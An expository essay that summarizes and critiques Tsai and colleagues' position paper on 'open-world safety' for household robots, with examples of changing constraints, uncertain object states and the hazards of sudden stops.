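In their October 2026 position paper, Tsai and colleagues argue that a household robot should keep to its safety requirements in situations nobody foresaw, even when it can't finish its task. They call this *open-world safety*. It requires that the robot's constraints fit the current situation and that the robot still have a way to satisfy them.

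The lamp example shows how the usual reading of a constraint can become incomplete. "Don't knock over the pitcher" normally means keeping the arm away from the pitcher, but once the lamp's cord is around the pitcher's handle, it also limits how the robot may move the lamp. If the robot can't see where the cord runs, Tsai and colleagues want it to look from another angle or ask the user, and to leave the lamp alone until it knows. They suggest testing this by repeating the same request and changing only where the cord runs.

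Constraints can also depend on what happened earlier. In another of their examples, a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted before it finishes rinsing the cloth. Someone later asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The folded cloth looks clean, and a carelessly kept record might list it as cleaned because the robot had started rinsing it. Tsai and colleagues would have the robot keep treating the cloth as dirty until it has evidence that the rinse worked.

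Even with the right constraint, a robot can run out of safe options. A sudden stop can spill a hot drink or make a robot lose its balance, though engineers often treat stopping as the safe response to any problem. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees.

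The extra 0.14 seconds matters if someone steps in front of a moving robot. At half a metre per second, with steady braking, the gentler stop takes about 22 centimetres instead of 18. A robot that models its cup as empty may therefore start braking too late to avoid both hitting the person and spilling the drink. Refusing a task halfway through poses a similar problem, since the robot still has to put the drink down somewhere.

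Tsai and colleagues respond to the objection that robots will handle these problems as they become more capable. They argue that a robot at the limit of its abilities can fail at a task and still act safely. For example, a robot that can't deliver a hot drink may still be able to set it down away from people, which they count as a good outcome. The argument is convincing within limits, but they assume that the robot has enough information, time and control to act safely, and in the steel bowl case it lacks the information. The paper also reports no experiments of its own.

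Their proposal also needs someone to specify what the robot must protect. A broad requirement such as "don't start a fire" avoids listing every hazard, but the robot then has to infer that steel in a microwave can start one. A narrow rule about metal is easier to enforce, but someone has to think of it first. Tsai and colleagues also advise treating unresolved facts as unknown rather than safe. Like VIRF's open-world assumption, this helps only if the robot identifies the bowl's material as uncertain.
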